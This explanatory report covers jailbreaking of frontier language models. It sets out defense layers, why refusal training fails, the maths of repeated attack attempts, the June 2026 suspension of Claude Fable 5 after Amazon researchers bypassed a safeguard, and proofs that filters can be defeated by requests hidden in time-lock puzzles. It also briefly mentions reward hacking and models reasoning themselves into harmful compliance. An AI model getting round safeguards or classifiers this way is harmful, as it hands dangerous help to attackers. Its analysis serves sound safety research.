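# Can an AI model be made jailbreak-proof? How vulnerability is compared across frontier models, and what a relative security standard would mean

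## What a jailbreak is and why models remain open to it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers train the models to refuse requests for such help and put further checks around them. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past those safeguards and obtains help the developer meant to block.

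Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and researchers still find them in the newest models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that researchers do so consistently and that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, tested 39 models, and none matched its ordinary safety rating when under jailbreak attack. Since nearly every model has some weakness, finding one does little to distinguish a model from the others, but models do differ in how much effort a jailbreak takes and what an attacker gains from it.

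### What counts as a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early formal definition of a jailbreak attempt. Given a prompt P that asks for something the developer trained the model to avoid, an attacker attempts a jailbreak by submitting a modified prompt P′ to get an on-topic answer to P. The attacker uses an ordinary chat window, cannot see the model's parameters or training data, and may adapt each new prompt to earlier replies. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a "failure of invariance", in which a change in wording turns a refusal into an answer even though the harmful intent stays the same.

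That leaves open how good the answer has to be. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply, whatever its accuracy. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven earlier studies and found that they used different tests. One searched replies for stock refusal phrases, another asked a second model whether the reply broke OpenAI's usage policy, and others scored harmfulness. The same attack can therefore have very different success rates in different papers. *JailMeter* counts a reply as a jailbreak only if it answers the original question completely and on topic. A reply with no refusal phrase and no useful content would count as a jailbreak under the phrase search but not under this rule.

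People outside research also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after Anthropic launched it in June 2026, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. The answer depends largely on what the safeguards are for, a point that Kumari's *Explained* takes from Microsoft's definition. For example, Anthropic does not treat extracting Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) as a security risk, because it publishes its models' system prompts.

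Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests that were probably harmless. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, though each tester defines "most" differently.

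In all of these, the user is the attacker. In prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user may be the victim. Some unwanted behaviour involves no attacker. In reward hacking, for example, a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes misuse from misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

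Gray Swan, which also runs contests in breaking AI models, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker has separate benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and reward hacking, and their units differ. It puts the chance of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra giving help with chemical weapons in one attempt at 1.4%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports prompt-injection success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

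### The layers of a deployed system

Developers begin with refusal training, in which they take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on human or AI feedback until it declines harmful requests. This training changes the model's own parameters.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check the requests sent to a model and the answers it gives. When a Fable 5 classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and block harmless ones, so Anthropic sets them to also block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin. Widening the margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that one update cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about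 85% in the company's own testing. The company expected fewer fallbacks on everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

Monitoring is a slower safeguard that checks past conversations for patterns of misuse that no single message reveals, and the developer can ban accounts based on the results. Access limits determine who can use a model. For example, Anthropic built Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, but released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

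Both Anthropic and OpenAI call this stacking of imperfect measures "defense in depth". If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are independent, only one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. In practice, a prompt odd enough to confuse the model may confuse a classifier for the same reason, in which case more will get through.

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, loses most of the stack of defenses. Users who run the model on their own machines need no account and can leave out the classifiers. The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but users can undo it with further training.

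### Why refusal training leaves gaps

A developer cannot test every input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10^80 strings of twenty words. Nearly all are nonsense, but real prompts can be thousands of words long. Attackers can also combine jailbreak techniques. Ten techniques that mix freely give 1,023 combinations for a single wording of the request.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, leading models of early 2023, and labelled the replies by hand. On 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), the best single method, in both cases a combination of simpler ones, succeeded on 94% with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. An attacker who could choose among 28 methods for each request succeeded on all 32 with either model. Claude had apparently been trained specifically to resist harmful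 role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but other methods still worked on every request. Those models are long out of date, but the researchers' two explanations have held up better.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other so that the model is unlikely to refuse. The conflict is built into the training formula. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, OpenAI's formula rewarded answers that people preferred, but it also penalised drift from the original model and included a term for predicting ordinary text, so safety had to be traded off against both. To test their explanation, the researchers changed the one element of a prompt that was supposed to create the conflict. GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 22% to 6% for one family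 of prompts and from 25% to zero for another.

Their other explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a vast and varied mass of text, while safety training uses a much smaller set of examples, so the model can handle some requests that its safety training didn't cover. The most telling evidence comes from comparing two generations of model. When the researchers put harmful requests into one unusual format, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. The more capable GPT-4 could read the format, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. Because greater ability had made the model more vulnerable here, Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not solve the problem alone.

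Even with perfect coverage, some requests would be harmless or harmful depending on who makes them. A security professional testing a client's network and a criminal attacking it may type the same words. Anthropic calls exploit development and penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) high-risk dual use, and says legitimate work differs in who does it and under what authorization. A user can't prove authorization just by claiming it in a prompt. Better refusal training doesn't solve this problem, so the developer must either block some honest users or find a way to verify them.

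Wei and colleagues had no access to the inner workings of commercial models and called their confirmation of the two hypotheses indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) kept both hypotheses and tried to refine them, but still described the reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood". Most newer results are consistent with the hypotheses. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed in combination, and reported support for mismatched generalization. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), safety tuning on some kinds of prompt failed to protect against others, and most of the kinds left out of the tuning became more effective. The same paper attributes part of the problem to competing objectives, because an abrupt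 refusal conflicts with the model's tendency to continue text coherently.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, complicate the 2023 account. According to *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), open models' attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from below 5% to between 60% and 95% after further training on harmless material such as mathematics and code. In a substantial share of these failures, the model's own reasoning led it to comply instead of refusing. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found a similar pattern, in which the written reasoning identified a risk and a later step overrode it. This looks more like competing objectives than poor coverage, because the model had flagged the danger. The conflict now seems to arise inside the model's reasoning as well as from an attacker's wording.

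Researchers have also tried to remove this weakness through training. The consistency-training paper describes rewarding a model for giving a disguised request the same refusal it gives the plain one. The training used 100 harmful requests and the test used 100 new ones, but the disguises had the same format in both. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about new requests than about new kinds of disguise, which are what attackers look for.

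One conclusion of the 2023 paper now looks too strong. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter cannot flag content it cannot read. Anthropic relies on classifiers smaller than the model. It says that they make jailbreaks of Fable 5 very resource-intensive and that no universal jailbreak had been discovered by 30 June 2026, though this is a developer's account of its own product. Still, a filter may need to match the model only in what it can read, not in every ability.

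### Three meanings of "jailbreak-proof"

A model that refused every request would be jailbreak-proof, but it would also be useless. The safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore compares models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For models that remain useful, "jailbreak-proof" can mean three different things.

"Jailbreak-proof" can mean that no prompt can jailbreak the model. Testing can disprove this claim with a single successful jailbreak, but it can never prove it. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model, and mathematical proofs show that there are limits to what filters can do.

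"Jailbreak-proof" can also mean that no attacker with a stated budget finds a working prompt. The claim is meaningless unless it states that budget, which may be in money, expert hours or attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, takes this approach. Its testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Under the same conditions, they found no working prompts for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though such prompts may well exist.

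The third meaning is that a successful jailbreak leads to no serious harm. Other layers of defense might catch the attacker in time, or the jailbreak might provide nothing beyond what existing tools already offer. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, drafted a rating scale based on that comparison with existing tools. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero for capability gain, though the forum stresses that zero does not mean harmless. A jailbreak can therefore lose its significance because another company released a stronger model with weaker safeguards.

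One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was largely about harm, since nobody denied that researchers had got a blocked behaviour out of the model. Expert red-teaming provides evidence about how much effort a jailbreak takes, but people often misread it as evidence that no working prompt exists.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

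1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1% and N is 1,000, this comes to 63%. In Gray Swan's public challenge of November 2026, break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The table applies the formula to these rates, which are only a rough guide to jailbreaks because Gray Swan's contests also include prompt injections.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
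|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 693 |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% | 231 |
| 11.4% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 6 |

Real jailbreak attempts are not independent. Repeating a prompt does not improve the chance of success if the system always answers it the same way, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that a success rate over N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are "genuinely different".

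Requests also vary in difficulty. If one harmful request in a hundred succeeds 10% of the time and the other ninety-nine never do, the average chance per attempt is still 0.1%. But after 1,000 attempts on each request, only 1% of them have succeeded at least once, where the formula predicts 63%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this variation by giving p a Beta distribution with parameters α and β instead of a single value. The expected chance of at least one success is then 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. For a given average p, any spread in p lowers this chance.

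Skill has the opposite effect, because a good attacker learns from each failure and so raises p over time. Skill also seems to vary widely. In Gray Swan's contest, 4,508 participants sent about 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. At that rate, almost anyone who sent the average number should have succeeded, but only 1,179 people did. Many of the rest probably gave up after a few tries, but it seems unlikely that everyone had the same chance per message. Messages within a conversation also build on one another, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's argument that single-prompt tests may miss how models behave as a conversation develops.

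Bans limit N, the number of attempts an attacker can make. Suppose each attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success (p), and each failure carries a 5% risk that the developer closes the account. The chance of a success before the ban is then p/(p + 0.05(1 − p)), or about 2%. The attacker would need about 35 accounts for an even chance, so the difficulty of a jailbreak now depends on how hard it is to open a new account. Monitoring can also bring p back down if it helps the developer find a working technique in time to fix it. Neither measure works on an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machine, where only time and computing power limit N.

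## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted two AI models after it learned of a single jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and switched it off for all users worldwide on the night of 12 June, together with the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls the restriction the first time the US government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

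Both sides accepted that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagreed about how much harm the bypass could do and whether Anthropic had refused to fix it.

### The release and an early jailbreak claim

The government's worries began before Fable 5. In April, Anthropic decided that its first Mythos model's hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 US technology and financial firms so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before criminals found them. About 40 more companies joined later. Anthropic says Mythos 5, the June version, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

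Fable 5 made the same underlying model available to the public, so much depended on its safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which here means one that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, a change that it said hurt its relationship with customers.

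Soon after the launch, a hacker who posts as Pliny the Liberator claimed a jailbreak unrelated to Amazon and published screenshots of replies about cyberattacks, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of these replies did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. In its view, Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals, as people can with nearly every language model, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. The company also said that a wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content from the model.

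SecurityWeek's report includes no independent test of the screenshots, so readers have only Pliny's and Anthropic's conflicting accounts. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that Fable 5's guardrails were supposed to prevent its use for cyberattacks, but that the restriction had lasted only days. If getting past a refusal counts as a jailbreak, Pliny's claim is unremarkable and probably true, but Anthropic's definition also requires the model to give meaningful help with a high-risk activity such as a sophisticated cyberattack.

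### From Amazon's report to a worldwide shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and has invested at least $13 billion in it since 2023. Days after Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards, and the company promptly told Anthropic. For *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen people on the various sides about what happened next. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy did so that day, and stressed that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

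Other reports make this look less accidental. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon's spokesperson would not discuss any of it, saying that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details.

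Some of the officials already distrusted Anthropic. According to *Washington Post* reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company once the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The Amazon report may therefore have prompted a decision that some officials already wanted.

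The accounts of Friday 12 June differ too. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time and was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

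Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access, but it did not order a shutdown. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and The Straits Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter also covered "deemed exports", a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it, so the licence requirement applied to a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as a customer in Toronto.

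Anthropic would therefore have had to know the citizenship of each user, including its own employees, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the order. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check citizenship in real time, the company cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern, and Bloomberg likewise found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters had its own copy of the letter. According to its report, carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Freifeld, the Reuters reporter, quotes him as calling this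 risk "unacceptable". The letter therefore identified the users Lutnick was worried about, but Anthropic says it lacked any detail of how the danger arose and had to infer from conversations that a jailbreak had prompted the order.

Semafor's unnamed sources gave a more alarming reason, saying the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish how officials came to suspect this or what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak with the company. Without published evidence, the suspicion adds little to the case for the order.

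### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, published the administration's account on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks wrote that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw. He said he believed all this to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so his post is not a first-hand record of the calls.

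Unnamed officials gave much the same account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). One source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that the finding was not a real issue and that the company would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve it.

Neither side has released a record of the calls, but their accounts differ less than they seem to. Anthropic agrees that it argued the jailbreak was minor and that it left the model up until the letter arrived. An official who believed the danger was real would have seen that as a refusal. The length of the deadline matters more, because Anthropic announced its eventual fix 18 days after the order. If it had only 90 minutes, it could have met the government's demand only by withdrawing the models.

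The two sides also disagree about what the government had accepted before the launch. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. An earlier Axios report, citing a source close to the company, said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to honour a new executive order on cybersecurity, which was a week old at the launch. According to DW, the order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. One official also said that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic did know of the risk, and had said so publicly when it released the model.

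### What Amazon found, and Anthropic's retest

According to Anthropic's account of 30 June, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic had mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit code. The later account is somewhat less favourable to the company, though Anthropic still describes everything in the report as routine defensive work.

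Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It says that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also says that eight models produced the exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

If these results are right, someone who wanted this particular help in June 2026 did not need to jailbreak Fable 5 to get it. However, the results rely on Anthropic's own account, and the company had a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic does not state in its post how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance the testers gave. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, and if even Haiku could write the exploit code, the task was too easy to distinguish a Mythos-class model from an ordinary one. The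 retest is therefore good evidence that the reported output was unexceptional, but much weaker evidence about what Fable 5 would have done if someone had used the same technique on a harder target. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but showing that other models can match the easy results cannot establish that.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department on information technology, read the Amazon report before the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. She is more critical of the government than Anthropic is. She does not think the finding amounts to a bypass, because the model did what software defenders need it to do, and she told Axios that the government's response was "way out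 of line" with the report. She also writes that other American models have almost all of Fable 5's capabilities or soon will, which is consistent with the retest, though she does not report running any tests herself. She is an independent expert, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the report.

Her argument does not explain why Fable 5 had a safeguard against this work if it was ordinary defense. Anthropic's explanation is that its safeguards also block a safety margin of probably harmless requests, which it had made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The company says that the Amazon technique unlocked only requests within this margin, not the harmful behavior beyond it. This explanation is coherent, but Anthropic decides where the margin ends, and an outsider who sees a blocked request succeed cannot easily tell whether it was within the margin.

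### What would justify a recall

Anthropic objected mainly to the precedent. It wrote that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be cause for recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. The argument holds if no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic suspected on 12 June that perfect resistance was "not currently possible for any model provider", and by 30 June it was calling full robustness "probably impossible". It also expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has an interest in taking this view because its own model had just been jailbroken, but Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security experts share it and know of no technical fix.

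The administration's only answer came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. By this reasoning, a jailbreak calls for action only when the jailbroken model is dangerous enough. The rule would not affect most of the industry, so Anthropic's prediction of a general halt looks too strong for June 2026. It becomes more plausible as other developers catch up, because each new model at that level will presumably have some narrow jailbreak too. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems, which US export controls cannot reach, to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months.

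Even under the official's rule, it matters what the jailbreak unlocked. Sacks argued that a bypass is clearly serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. That would apply if the Amazon technique had unlocked Mythos-level hacking, but Anthropic denies that it did, and the government has not published evidence that it did. A better argument for the government is that researchers found a way through within days of the launch, so others might soon find a worse one. A cautious official might reasonably have wanted to pause the model while someone checked. That argument supports a short suspension and a quick review better than it supports an open-ended licence requirement for every foreign national.

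Anthropic was partly responsible for its own trouble. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes the irony that the company had spent months warning about the hacking powers of Mythos-class models and now had to argue that models already on the market could do similar things. The two claims are compatible because Anthropic was comparing other models only with the output in the Amazon report, not with the full ability of Mythos. Still, officials who had heard the warnings could hardly be expected to be convinced within an afternoon. Whether "other models can do it too" is a sound defense depends on the wider evidence on Mythos-class hacking.

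Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter from security professionals on 14 June that asked the government to lift the controls, SC Media reported. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) explains that the group helped draft the letter and wanted a more grounded and transparent process, although it believes that states have a right to regulate their companies. Anthropic likewise said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

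Lawyers and policy scholars doubted that export law was the right tool. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that were not designed for AI systems the public uses over the internet. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that export controls regulate goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Anthropic's model stays on its servers and only the answers travel, so it is unclear what the company exports when a user in Paris asks a question. Reddie thinks the legal authorities look broad enough at first glance, but that how they apply to AI in practice remains unsettled.

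Nolan quotes several politicians in France and Britain who saw the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI. The US government had justified its rule by the risk from China and Russia, but the rule also cut off hospitals, companies and researchers in allied countries.

### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, but by the next day the talks had reached an impasse. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. If the government did make that demand, it later dropped it, since it let Fable 5 return even though Anthropic openly predicted more jailbreaks.

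Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government was relying on control over who used it. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, and that the controls stayed in place for everyone else. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts the number of approved companies and institutions at more than 100. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in daily talks. OpenAI began working under a similar arrangement the same day, when it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government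 had approved.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic worked closely with the government to train the classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The level of detail matters because an attacker who tries many times is likely to get past the classifier eventually, even with a 1% chance per attempt.

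The fix covers one known technique. Tom's Hardware objected that the classifier detects the reported request but leaves the model's ability intact, so it does nothing about undiscovered techniques. Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same help. That would be harmless if Anthropic is right about the report, but then the fix did more to settle the dispute than to improve security.

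Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure, if accurate, counts against her claim that a meaningful fix was impossible, but the increase in false alarms supports her claim that defenders would be left with a weaker model. The figure applies to the model as it was that summer, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a later version.

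Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase of a government assessment, and it comes without test results. Lutnick's public comment was more guarded. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes him as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which confirms that a review took place but not what the reviewers thought of the safeguards. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards so highly, the original order becomes harder to explain, because Amazon's researchers had got past those same safeguards.

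In return for the release, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own post, Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the partners can test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

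techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as reserving the government's right to reconsider a licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the government's changeable approach, saying it did not help security and was bad for investors. Anthropic wrote that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it began drafting a severity scale with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose report had started the dispute.

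## Proofs that filters cannot be perfect

Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Several groups of researchers have tried to prove this. The most rigorous work concerns filters, which here means external checks, such as classifiers, that screen a model's prompts or answers without access to its inner workings.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter can both run much faster than the model and tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on a tool from cryptography. Quanta Magazine brought the result to a wider public in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), a title that omits the proof's limit to some models.

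### A fast filter in front of a slow model

The proof assumes a capable model that gives harmful answers to some prompts, and a filter that passes or rejects each prompt before it reaches the model. The filter's builders can train it on real data and by querying the model. Once in use, the filter has no access to the model's parameters and has much less computing time than the model. Filters are also small in practice, because a large one would make every request slower and more expensive. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

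The filter must also let harmless prompts through, or it could succeed by rejecting everything. Ball and colleagues represent honest users with a program that generates harmless prompts, and require the filter to accept nearly all of them. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) call this kind of requirement completeness, meaning that a system works as intended when nobody is attacking it.

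The cryptographic tool is the time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. It works like a box that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. The solver starts with a number r, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because only the maker knows the two primes, p and q, whose product is n. The maker can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. In real puzzles the primes are enormous and t may be in the billions. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut, but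 decades of experience suggest they don't.

The attack in Theorem 1 exploits this delay. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Because a filter could reject anything that looks like a puzzle, most of the technical work goes into disguising the puzzle so that the whole prompt looks like something an honest user might have sent. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot detect it, so it must either pass the harmful prompts or reject the harmless ones along with them.

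In the formal version of the theorem, a model that can spend about t steps defeats any filter limited to well under t^ε steps, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that Ball and colleagues leave unspecified. The theorem applies only to filters faster than the model, and the required gap depends on ε. For a model that can spend a trillion steps, the theorem covers filters at least 16 times faster than the model if ε is 0.9, but only filters at least a million times faster if ε is 0.5. It therefore doesn't establish that a filter with a tenth of the model's computing budget must fail.

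### Checking the answers instead

A filter on the model's answers may catch requests that a prompt filter misses, since a request hidden in the prompt may lead to a plainly dangerous answer. Ball and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that such a filter can also fail. For every model M, they construct a modified model M′, which runs about as fast as M, and a measure of harm under which M′ gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from M's harmless ones.

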